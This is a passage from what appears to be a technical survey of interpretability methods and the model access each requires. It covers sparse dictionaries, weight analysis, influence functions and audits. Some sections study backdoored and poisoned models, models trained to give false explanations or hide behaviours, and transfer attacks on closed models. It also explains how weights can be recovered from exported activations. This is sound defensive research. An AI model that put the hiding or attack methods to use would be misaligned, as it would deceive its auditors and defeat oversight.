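One approach is to replace the attention blocks with sparse units too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a set of sparse attention units that approximate an attention block. Together with transcoders, Lorsa units recovered induction, the mechanism in the "Aunt Sally" example, in a two-layer model that was too weak to show much else. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), Neuronpedia could make graphs with Lorsa units for Qwen3-1.7B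 by April 2026. For each unit, the site lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention.

This extension may not need a larger export, because in the usual design x(ℓ) + y(ℓ) is the input to the next attention block, and subtracting it from x(ℓ + 1) gives that block's output. But attention combines different tokens, so the export has to keep each text's tokens together and in order. A CLT export that shuffles individual tokens and discards their positions would not be enough.

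The other way is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that most attention weights become zero. Explaining 90% of an edge then took 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs. Computing each graph took several minutes instead of several hours. The extra training requires access to the weights, and the resulting graphs describe the retrained model.

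### Deep computations that look shallow

A CLT can also misrepresent the MLP computation. Its features can write to any later layer, so a feature in layer 1 can supply a result that the original model calculates in layer 10 from intermediate steps. The CLT reproduces the MLP outputs, but the graph omits those steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages the model to use one feature that writes to many layers instead of a separate feature for each layer. The penalty depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes equally strongly to 16 layers, that norm is only 4 times (√16) as large as for one layer, and the tanh in the penalty reduces the increase further. Sixteen separate features would have 16 times the penalty of one.

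Researchers demonstrated the problem on a two-layer network they built by hand so they would know how it worked. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and tests whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It had learned a first-layer feature for each of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and these features wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. The CLT's graph therefore shows one step, although the network takes two. Single-layer transcoders trained on the same network found the second step.

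The evidence from language models is less direct. The same researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and found that it often used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained single-layer transcoders used similar numbers throughout. They also studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software licence. With single-layer transcoders, the graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active on a made-up licence. With a CLT, the graph went almost directly from early token features to the answer, as if the model had memorised the text. No one knows which graph is right, and it may be the CLT's.

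Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* partially checks circuit tracing against earlier research. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with later years, and earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years after the starting one. Goodfire's CLT, with 589,824 features, matched the model's next token 59% of the time and contained features that promote later years. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and another contributed only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table. Goodfire notes that it selected the features using a single prompt, and that averaging over several might give a cleaner result.

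Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, which the CLT graph does not show. A researcher who suspects a missing step can compare the two kinds of graph, or delete the intermediate component from the original model and see whether the answer changes. Neither test would be possible through a service that returned only CLT graphs.

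### Using single-layer transcoders or neurons

Without a CLT, researchers can build the same kind of graph from single-layer transcoders. Each feature then writes to one layer, so the edge formula needs no sum:

A(s→t) = a_s · d_sᵀ · J · e_t

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this version on a Gemma 3 model that also processes images. In the illustrative model, 60 single-layer transcoders with 131,072 features each take up 129 GB in total, compared with 2.0 TB for the CLT. Graphs built with single-layer transcoders are longer, and errors interrupt more of their paths. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured a replacement score of 0.37 for single-layer transcoders and 0.61 for a CLT, although the completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.80. Both also predicted the direction of intervention effects about equally well.

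Building an attribution graph from neurons requires no dictionary, and therefore no bulk export. The researcher treats each strongly active neuron as a feature, whose encoder and decoder vectors are a row and a column of the MLP block's matrices. The provider can keep these matrices on the server and return the edges. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability, but the team still expects neuron graphs to yield useful results.

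A newer comparison is more favourable to neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds replacement models that keep only the most active neurons and add small learned corrections to each block's output. These models matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, and many of the transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. Training the corrections still requires activations, but the largest part of the simplest correction is one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix per layer, about 34 MB, compared with 2.1 GB for a transcoder.

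## Methods that need the weights or the training checkpoints

Building an attribution graph requires a model's weight matrices, but a provider can keep them on its server and return only the graph's edges. Other methods study the weights themselves, or the training that produced them. People often say that all of these methods need "full access", a term that covers three different needs. Sometimes a researcher must hold the weights, usually to explore them freely. More often, a server can run a calculation on the weights and return the result. Studies of training need several checkpoints from one run, which a developer could publish or serve like any other model. If a service hosted 50 checkpoints, a user could find out when the model learned a fact without holding any of them.

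| Method | Question | Least access |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-matrix analysis | What can a head or block respond to and write, whatever the prompt? | Matrix products, calculated on the server |
| Parameter decomposition | Which parts of the weights does the model use on this token? | Reads, and for some versions writes and gradients, on both sides of each matrix |
| Weight comparison | What did fine-tuning change? | Calculations on both versions |
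| Influence functions | Which training texts made this output more likely? | Gradients with respect to the weights, and the training data |
| Local learning coefficient | How complex a solution did training find? | Many small changes to a copy of the weights |
| Studies of training | When did a capability form? | Several checkpoints, with whatever access each experiment needs |

### Solving for a matrix from activations

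Keeping the weights on a server protects them only if the interface doesn't return activations on both sides of a matrix. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output y = Wx. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix turns (1, 0) into (2, 1) and (1, 1) into (5, 1). The first result is the matrix's first column. Subtracting it from the second result gives the other column, (3, 0), so the researcher now has the whole matrix. For larger matrices, the inputs become the columns of a matrix X and the outputs those of Y:

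Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

A weight matrix W can be calculated from its inputs X and outputs Y = WX if X has as many independent columns as the input has entries. In the illustrative model, the matrix that expands an MLP block's input from 4,096 entries to 16,384 neurons has 67 million weights. Its inputs for 4,096 tokens take up 34 MB, and its outputs, read just before the nonlinear function, take up 134 MB. Four or five prompts of 1,000 tokens would be about enough. Real activations barely vary in some directions, and rounding causes large errors there, so a careful researcher would use more tokens and find the best-fitting W.

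This calculation fails if there is a nonlinear step between the two hook points. For example, users can't calculate either matrix of an MLP block from the block's input and output, because the neurons apply a nonlinear function in between. Returning only the residual stream is therefore fairly safe, but adding full logits lets users calculate the unembedding matrix. Adding neuron activations lets them calculate the down-projection, and adding queries, keys, values and head results lets them calculate the attention matrices. A provider that offers bulk export at every hook point has in effect released the weights.

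### Analysing weight matrices directly

Activations show what a model does on particular prompts, while a weight matrix covers every possible prompt at once. The simplest way to take one apart is singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum:

W = Σ σ_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

Each term in the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix W measures how much of the direction v_i the input contains, multiplies that by σ_i, and writes the result along the direction u_i. If W writes to the residual stream, multiplying u_i by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' logits the term raises directly. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes the interpretability of such methods as limited. One likely reason is that the u_i must be perpendicular to one another, as must the v_i, but a model's mechanisms need not be arranged that way.

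Attention heads allow a more specific analysis. If x and x′ are the normalised residual-stream vectors of two tokens, then a head's score for the pair, leaving out the constant divisor and any encoding of position, is

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K x′) = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x′

The product in brackets is the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. To test whether a head copies words, a researcher can multiply the embedding of "Mary" by the OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. If "Mary" gets one of the highest scores, and most other words do the same when tested, the head copies. This test needs no prompt, and it can tell apart heads 10.0 and 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which have opposite effects on the answer. It is less reliable in later layers, where a token's vector has changed a lot since the embedding,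 so researchers still need patching to confirm what a head does.

A server could run these tests and return the ten highest-scoring tokens, which would disclose little. Letting users upload their own vectors would disclose much more. The OV matrix of one head in the illustrative model has 16.8 million entries, but its rank is at most 64, so 64 of its rows and 64 of its columns, about 520,000 numbers, normally determine the rest.

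### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts such that the model uses only a few of them on any one token. In the earliest version, from 2025, each part was as large as the whole model, which would be 26 GB per part in the illustrative model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts far smaller by splitting each matrix separately:

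W ≈ Σ u_c · v_cᵀ

This looks like singular value decomposition, but the directions don't have to be perpendicular and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. The method also decides what counts as a part by its effect on the model's output. A small network predicts a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each part on each input. Training then multiplies the part by a mask

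m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g_c is 1, the part stays whole. If g_c is 0, training may shrink it by any amount or remove it, and if g_c is 0.25 and r is 0.4, the part keeps 55% of its strength. The objective rewards three things: parts that add up to the original weights, a masked model whose output matches the original's, and importance values close to 0. The method recovered the correct mechanisms in small artificial networks whose workings the researchers already knew.

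Random masks can miss cases where parts cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises the logit of "truth" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes them together would label both unimportant, although the model uses each of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor method, VPD, which also uses gradients to search for the masks that do the most damage and trains against them. VPD adds a penalty on parts that are active too often, because one part could otherwise combine two unrelated computations.

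Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It seems to be the largest model decomposed in full, apart from its embedding and unembedding matrices. VPD split the other 24 matrices into about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. The model's loss was 2.71. With random masks it rose to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training compute. Keeping only the parts with an importance above 0 gave a loss of 2.94, which the original had reached after 12%. The decomposition withstood 20 steps of adversarial search moderately well, but a 160-step search found masks that made the output useless. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such searches isn't necessarily desirable.

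When the team replaced all the MLP blocks, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the methods had the same training objective. VPD is more distinctive in covering attention, which transcoders don't. Many of its parts span several heads, and in one layer a query part and a key part together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The team also hand-edited the weights involved in predicting emotions to show that the parts are precise enough to change.

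Cao and colleagues applied their method, ASPD, to larger models, but decomposed only one matrix in each for their main comparison. The largest was an attention output matrix in Qwen3-8B. ASPD trains the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output from its input, so training needs no signal from the end of the model. The features of a sparse autoencoder, trained at the same time, determine which parts are active. To test interpretability, they showed a language model four texts on which a part was active and one from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma 2 2B, it was right 62% of the time with ASPD and 20% with VPD, the rate expected from guessing. Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves on models far larger than the one its developers had used, so poor settings may explain some of the gap. ASPD also found parts in GPT-2 small that match known heads of the "Mary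 and John" circuit, such as one that detects a repeated name.

A provider could run either method and return each part's label and its importance on the user's prompt. Handing over VPD's parts would release the model, since they add up to the weights. Letting a researcher run VPD remotely would disclose just as much. Changing a matrix at one token has the same effect as changing its output there, so a researcher with read, write and gradient access to the input and output of every matrix could do the training, but could also solve for the matrices. ASPD needs less access, because its training uses only exported activations. At the 2 billion tokens that Cao and colleagues used, the export for one attention output matrix in the illustrative model would take 49 TB, covering the matrix's inputs and outputs and the residual stream. ASPD's parts don't have to add up to the matrix, but a researcher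 could still solve for it from the exported inputs and outputs.

### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W to W + ΔW, so ΔW isolates what the extra training did. If the developer used a LoRA adapter, ΔW is the product of two thin matrices. An adapter with 16 directions for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Researchers can list the directions the adapter reads and writes and translate them into tokens, as they can with singular vectors.

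*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) discusses several attempts to automate this. Diff Interpretation Tuning trains models to describe their own weight changes in words. Other researchers detect poisoned adapters from statistics such as the spread of singular values, but detectors that work on familiar attacks often fail on new ones.

Comparing the weights of two versions of a model requires both versions, but the researcher doesn't have to hold them. A provider could run the comparison and return the size of the change in each matrix and the tokens most affected. Sharing the full difference, ΔW, is more sensitive when the starting model's weights are public. If a company has privately fine-tuned an open-weight model, anyone with ΔW can add it to the public weights to get the company's model. ΔW alone isn't enough to run the model if the starting weights are closed.

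### Weights read by language models

In November 2026, several groups tested whether language models can read weights as text. The work began with a blog post in which MIT researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell from the weights alone what small networks had learned to do. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) dates the post to November 2. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the tests at the Alan Turing Institute and reported the results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game for all 12 game-playing networks, but performed at chance when the team shuffled the weights.

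Most of this ability seems to come from the first layer. Each weight there belongs to a known square of the game board and a known kind of object, so a person can also see the layout in a simple heatmap of the weights. The team trained networks on three new games to see what else Astra could read. For a Whac-A-Mole game, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but it thought the player collected moles by stepping on them and missed that the "do nothing" action hits the mole.

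*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found a similar limit with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly in single runs. Ahmed gave the model the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network, and no tools. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos in ten classes, it correctly identified which outputs were vehicles and which were animals. When Ahmed reordered the classes, it still found the two groups, but it named the classes in their usual order and misidentified every pair it interpreted. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

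Safety auditors would most like to use weight reading to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, without knowing the trigger. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two language models of 190 million parameters as text and told it that one was poisoned to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the team had added it afterwards. Guessing would give 7 or more about 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword. In the 10 runs where the poison had been present throughout training, it pointed to rare tokens whose embeddings had changed, which probably came from the gibberish and not from the trigger. Given two adapters, Astra also chose the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases when that adapter always lied or ran a scam, but did no better than chance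 when the malice depended on a trigger.

Specialised training helps on very small networks. Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about transformers of about 2,000 weights, using only examples with harmless defects. Although its training included no backdoors, it detected them with an AUROC of 0.93 for one kind of attack and 0.81 across four kinds. At a threshold that caught 94% of the first kind, it wrongly flagged 20% of clean models. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in full matrices will take too much computation beyond a few million weights. The illustrative model has 13 billion weights, which would fill 13,000 prompts of a million tokens each even at one token per weight.

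Having the weights may also matter less than being able to compute with them or run the model. According to Ahmed, Astra couldn't tell from weights alone which of two language models in the MIT tests was sycophantic, but it could when it was able to inspect their attention patterns. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) studies clinical prediction networks and separates access to weights from the ability to compute. It reports that MIT's edits of larger models also relied on code and repeated evaluation. A provider could run a reading model on its own servers and return the report, but it would have to check that the report doesn't reproduce weights.

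### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training text had counted slightly more. Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", and let L be the loss on the training text. The estimate is

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the total training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in each weight. Suppose a model has two weights, ∇f is (1, 1), ∇L is (−4, −1), and H has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then H⁻¹∇L is (−2, −2) and the influence is 4, so more emphasis on this text would raise f.

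With 13 billion weights, H would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, so researchers approximate it one weight matrix at a time. Neither the approximation nor the gradients require access to the weights. For a single token, the gradient with respect to a matrix is g · xᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and g is the gradient at its output. The dot product of two such gradients is (g₁ · g₂)(x₁ · x₂), which can be computed from the inputs and output gradients alone.

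The training data is the harder requirement to meet. A service that returned the most influential texts would disclose part of the developer's data, which may include private or copyrighted material. Users could instead send their own candidate texts and receive a score for each. The formula gives a score for any text, including one the model never trained on, so a high score doesn't prove that the text was in the training data. This helps keep the data private, but a user who doesn't know the data can't learn which text caused the behaviour.

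The estimate also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, where a small change in the data would move the weights only slightly, but large language models usually stop training well before that. A related method avoids the Hessian by taking the dot product of the two gradients at several checkpoints and adding up the results, weighted by the learning rate, so it needs the checkpoints as well as the data.

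### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the volume of weights near a model's trained values shrinks as we require their loss to be closer to the trained model's. For a model with one weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so the volume shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the volume shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The second minimum is flatter, meaning the loss rises more slowly as w moves away from 0, so it takes less precision to specify. Researchers therefore treat λ as a measure of complexity.

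No one can calculate this volume for a large network, so researchers sample weights close to the trained ones, w*. The sampling repeatedly takes a small gradient step, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples and β is usually 1/ln n. Settings such as the step size and the strength of the pull affect the result, so λ is mainly useful for comparing checkpoints under identical settings. A jump or drop between two checkpoints suggests that the model has reorganised how it computes, and tells the researcher where to look with other methods.

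A remote service could return λ as a single number, which would disclose almost nothing about the weights. But the computation is demanding. Each step needs a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to every weight, so a user would need a private 26 GB copy of the illustrative model for each checkpoint. A service like Tinker doesn't offer this, because it updates only an adapter.

### How capabilities form, and why open weights aren't always enough

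To find out when a capability forms, researchers run the same probe or patching experiment on many checkpoints. The experiment needs the same access to each checkpoint as it would to a finished model, so a provider can serve the checkpoints without releasing them. Storing 150 checkpoints of the illustrative model takes 3.9 TB, less than a sixth of one bulk export for a sparse autoencoder, and the server can load them one at a time.

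The spacing of the checkpoints limits what a study can find. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal state can change abruptly even when the new training data resembles the old. If an attention head learns to copy within 200 training steps and the developer saved a checkpoint every 5,000, researchers can see that the change happened but not how. Serving checkpoints reveals how the model's abilities grew during training, and early checkpoints may answer harmful requests because they predate safety training. A provider could serve only the checkpoints' activations on fixed texts.

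Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are never sufficient for mechanistic interpretability, and that open weights are sufficient only "sometimes", because some questions are about what produced the model. For example, one version of the graph of how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence suggested that the model had memorised the text. Researchers can't tell from Gemma's weights how often the licence appeared in the training data, and that count would help to settle which version is right. Ordinary tests have the same problem, because a model may seem to work out answers that it is recalling if the test questions overlap with its training data.

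Other questions require training more models. To show that a design choice caused a mechanism, researchers need to compare the model with one trained without that choice, which requires the training code. Results from several runs with different random starting points are also stronger evidence, because a circuit found in one model may be an accident of that run. Michaelov and colleagues therefore recommend using models released with their data, code and checkpoints where possible. These models are mostly small, so researchers usually can't find out how a capability formed in the strongest open-weight models.

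## Working without a missing kind of access

Nothing can replace training checkpoints that a developer never released. Gradient, write and read access each have substitutes, though most of these take more computing or answer a narrower question.

### Estimating gradients with forward passes

A researcher with write access but no gradients can use finite differences, which means changing an activation slightly and measuring how much the output moves. Let M be the objective, h the activation at one site, v a direction and ε a small number. Then

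slope of M along v ≈ (M(h + εv) − M(h)) / ε

Getting a gradient from forward passes alone takes one pass for each direction, plus one shared pass with no change. The full gradient at one site in the illustrative model has 4,096 entries, so it takes 4,097 forward passes. A single backward pass gives the same vector, along with the gradients at every other site.

If the step ε is too small, bfloat16 rounding can erase it. If it is too large, the slope estimate is off because the model's response is not linear. If M = x² and x = 3, the true slope is 6, but a step of 1 gives 16 − 9 = 7. Stepping in both directions, to 4 and 2, gives (16 − 4) / 2 = 6 but takes twice as many passes.

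Estimating gradients with forward passes takes fewer passes if the researcher cares about only a few directions. One head's result has 64 entries before the output projection, so estimating the gradient with respect to it takes 65 passes, one unchanged and one for each entry. If 100 SAE features are active on a token, 101 passes give the slope along each feature's decoder vector. Each changed pass also shows the effect on every logit, whereas a backward pass gives the gradient of only one objective.

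A researcher without gradients can replace attribution patching with exact patching. If h is the corrupted activation, v is the clean activation minus h, and ε is 1, then h + εv is the clean activation, so the finite difference is an exact patch. Each patch takes one pass, the same as a slope estimate, and has no approximation error. Testing 60 layers at 20 positions takes 1,200 patched runs, compared with three passes for attribution patching.

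Researchers can also build attribution graphs without gradients. The edges are linear effects in the local replacement model, so a finite change measures them exactly, apart from rounding. The researcher adds a source feature's contribution to the run, holds the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs fixed, and reads how the input to each later feature changes. The interface has to let the researcher fix all of those quantities in the same run. One run gives all the edges out of one source, while a backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so with 5,000 active features either method takes about 5,000 passes.

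Losing gradient access most affects methods that train something inside the model. Distributed alignment search, for example, needs the full gradient at its site at every training step. With one pair of prompts per step, 1,000 steps would take about 4.1 million forward passes without gradient access, compared with 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes with it.

### Changing many sites in one run

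Patching all 3,840 attention heads separately takes 3,840 runs per pair of prompts. Random joint perturbation changes them all in every run. For each head, the researcher tosses a coin and moves the head's output a small fraction ε of the way towards its clean value (s = +1) or the same distance in the opposite direction (s = −1). If e is the effect of a head and the changes are small, the effects roughly add up:

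change in M ≈ ε · Σ s_i · e_i

To estimate the effect of head j, the researcher multiplies the change in each run by s_j / ε and averages over the runs. The other heads' effects cancel on average, because their signs match s_j only half the time. They still add noise, and after R runs the variance of the estimate is

variance ≈ (sum of the squared effects of the other heads) / R

Suppose 20 heads each have an effect of 0.5 and the rest have none. The squared effects add up to 5, so after 500 runs the typical error in each head's estimate is √(5/500) = 0.1. These 20 heads then stand out fairly clearly, and the researcher can patch the 50 heads with the largest estimates one at a time to get their exact effects. This takes about 550 runs in total.

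The noise depends on the size of the effects, not the number of sites, so the method helps most when only a few of very many sites matter. It works badly on the residual stream, where the same information passes through layer after layer. If 20 sites each had an effect of 5, the squared effects would add up to 500, and reducing the error to 0.5 would take 2,000 runs. Exact patching of all 1,200 sites would take fewer runs. Because the method makes small changes, it measures slopes, so like attribution patching it misses heads on the flat part of a sigmoid.

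Random directions are also a poor way to estimate the whole gradient at one site. With R random runs, the squared error is about 4,095/R times the squared length of the gradient, so after 4,096 runs the error is still about as large as the gradient. Changing one entry at a time gives a nearly exact answer in the same number of runs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that some attacks on closed models estimate gradients indirectly from many queries, although an attacker with internal access could compute them directly.

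### Editing the prompt

Without write access, a researcher can still change the prompt. They can delete a word, swap one name for another, or compare two prompts that differ in a single fact. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and comparing the outputs amounts to the first two runs of activation patching. The comparison shows that the landmark affects the output, but not which layers or heads use it.

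Deleting the tokens of a 1,000-token prompt one at a time takes 1,000 runs. Like ablating heads one at a time, this misses information that occurs twice. If two sentences each reveal the answer, deleting either one changes nothing.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies, and in only 1 of 30 after the researchers' agent renamed the parameters to a and b. The mistake seems to have come more from the names than from the arithmetic. For each odd behaviour, the agent tests 5 to 15 edits with 30 replies each, at a total cost of about $1 to $2.

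Sampled text gives a noisy estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two versions with 30 replies each has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it moved the rate by at least 50 points and ineffective if by at most 15, so noise would rarely move an edit from one category to the other. When the behaviour is a choice between two tokens, log-probabilities would give the rate from a single call.

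An edit can also change more than the researcher intended. The team filtered out experiments that altered several things at once and behaviours that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a small rewording.

### Using an adapter to write

Users can also change a model's activations through a service that runs their own LoRA adapters. A rank-one adapter adds a(b · x) to the output of a weight matrix, where x is the matrix's input and the user chooses the vectors a and b. If b · x equals 1 at every token, the adapter adds the fixed vector a each time, exactly as steering does. This is roughly possible when the matrix's inputs share a large component m that hardly varies between tokens, because setting b to m divided by its squared length then makes b · x close to 1.

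On the attention output projection in one layer of the illustrative model, such an adapter has 8,192 numbers and takes up 16 kB. If b · x varies between 0.9 and 1.1, the steering strength varies by up to 10% either way. The strength may be far off at the first token, where many models have unusually large activations. To find m, the researcher needs read access or a copy of the model, so the trick suits open-weight models on someone else's servers better than closed ones.

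A user can try several strengths of an adapter by scaling it, without training again. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) note in *How to train your model organism* that scaling an adapter by a factor q gives the same model as averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, with weight q on the fine-tuned ones.

Many fine-tuning services accept only training examples, so customers can choose the behaviour they want but not the direction that training uses to produce it. This can change behaviour effectively, and in AxBench LoRA did much better than steering with a difference of means. But it can't test whether a particular direction represents a concept. Adapters can't be used for patching either, because they can't copy an activation from one run into another.

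### Log-probabilities and stand-in models

For detection, log-probabilities can replace some of what activation reads provide. In lie detection, they came fairly close to matching activations on familiar kinds of lie, but did no better than guessing on models that researchers had trained to lie.

Researchers can also study an open-weight model in place of the closed one, but their findings about its internals are only hypotheses about the closed model. They can't apply a probe or steering vector from one directly to the other. The two models' activation vectors may have different widths, and even if both have 4,096 entries, each model has learned its own coordinates, so entry 17 in one doesn't correspond to entry 17 in the other. Fitting a map between them would require activations from both models on the same texts, and the researcher can't get the closed model's activations. Directions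 and dictionaries can carry over between versions of one model, as when SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked on its chat version. That helps with a closed model only if another version of it is public.

Prompts found using one model can work on an unrelated one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient-based search on an open model and giving the resulting prompt to the closed one. Researchers can test explanations in the same way. For example, they might find that an open model's mistake depends on a parameter's name, then rename the parameter in the closed model's prompt. If the mistake disappears in both models, both respond to the name, although they may process it differently inside.

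### Asking the model to explain itself

The easiest substitute for looking inside a model is to ask it why it did something. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works when the explanations are true, missing or false. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed attributes. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the attributes. Some copies also learned to give the real reason, and others a false one that named different attributes.

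GPT-5.1 then played the auditor. It saw ten random inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote down a rule. A second model used that rule to predict the decisions on 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly, with a margin of about two points either way:

| Extra information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
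|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Attribution graphs | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for explanations worked best when they were true and slightly misled the auditor when they were false. An auditor usually doesn't know which case applies. Gradients helped in all three cases because they responded to whether an attribute affected the decision. The logit lens results depended mostly on which attribute it was reading.

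Part of the gradients' advantage comes from the rules of the test. With only three example decisions instead of ten, relevance patching was about 10 points ahead of having no tool for models that gave no explanation or a false one. An auditor who could choose the inputs could change each of the ten attributes in turn instead of using gradients, which would take ten more queries per input. Zhong and colleagues allowed only random inputs and name adaptive querying as a next step.

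The logit lens result may also reflect damage to the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the car-buying models with a gentler method, because the originals wrote noticeably worse than ordinary Gemma. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat ability recovered most. In a separate collection of 19 models with planted quirks, it also worked better on models whose general knowledge was closest to the original model's, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A benchmark built on damaged models can therefore make read access look less useful than it is.

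A model's explanations can be useful even if they are unreliable. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes an audit of text classifiers that explain their labels. If an attacker has poisoned the training data so that a trigger changes the label, the explanation often fails to match the input text. One query can reveal this mismatch without access to log-probabilities or activations. The mismatch is a weaker signal when the attacker also arranges for a plausible explanation.

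A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to the causes of its behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their pipeline on reasoning models, many behaviours had causes that a reader couldn't easily predict from the visible reasoning.

Where a provider offers fine-tuning, it can improve a model's self-reports. The same team fine-tuned models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their reply, using the team's own experiments to determine the correct answers. The models improved on prompts from a new source and on an existing test with hints planted in the questions. Earlier methods had transferred poorly. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on general benchmark questions.

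### How much auditors lose without internal access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can't examine a model rigorously. A model accepts too many inputs for anyone to test, so what an audit finds depends on which ones the auditor thinks to try. From inputs and outputs alone, filters and other components are also hard to study separately. Finite testing can find failures but can't rule out others. Internal access allows stronger attacks, direct checks of what a model represents, and fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities.

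In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed had only API access, but it also lacked the training data, so the result doesn't show how much not having activations mattered.

Later work compared the tools more directly, using a language model as the auditor so that the test could run many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each investigation. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, in which another model wrote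 many openings for the target to continue as plain text.

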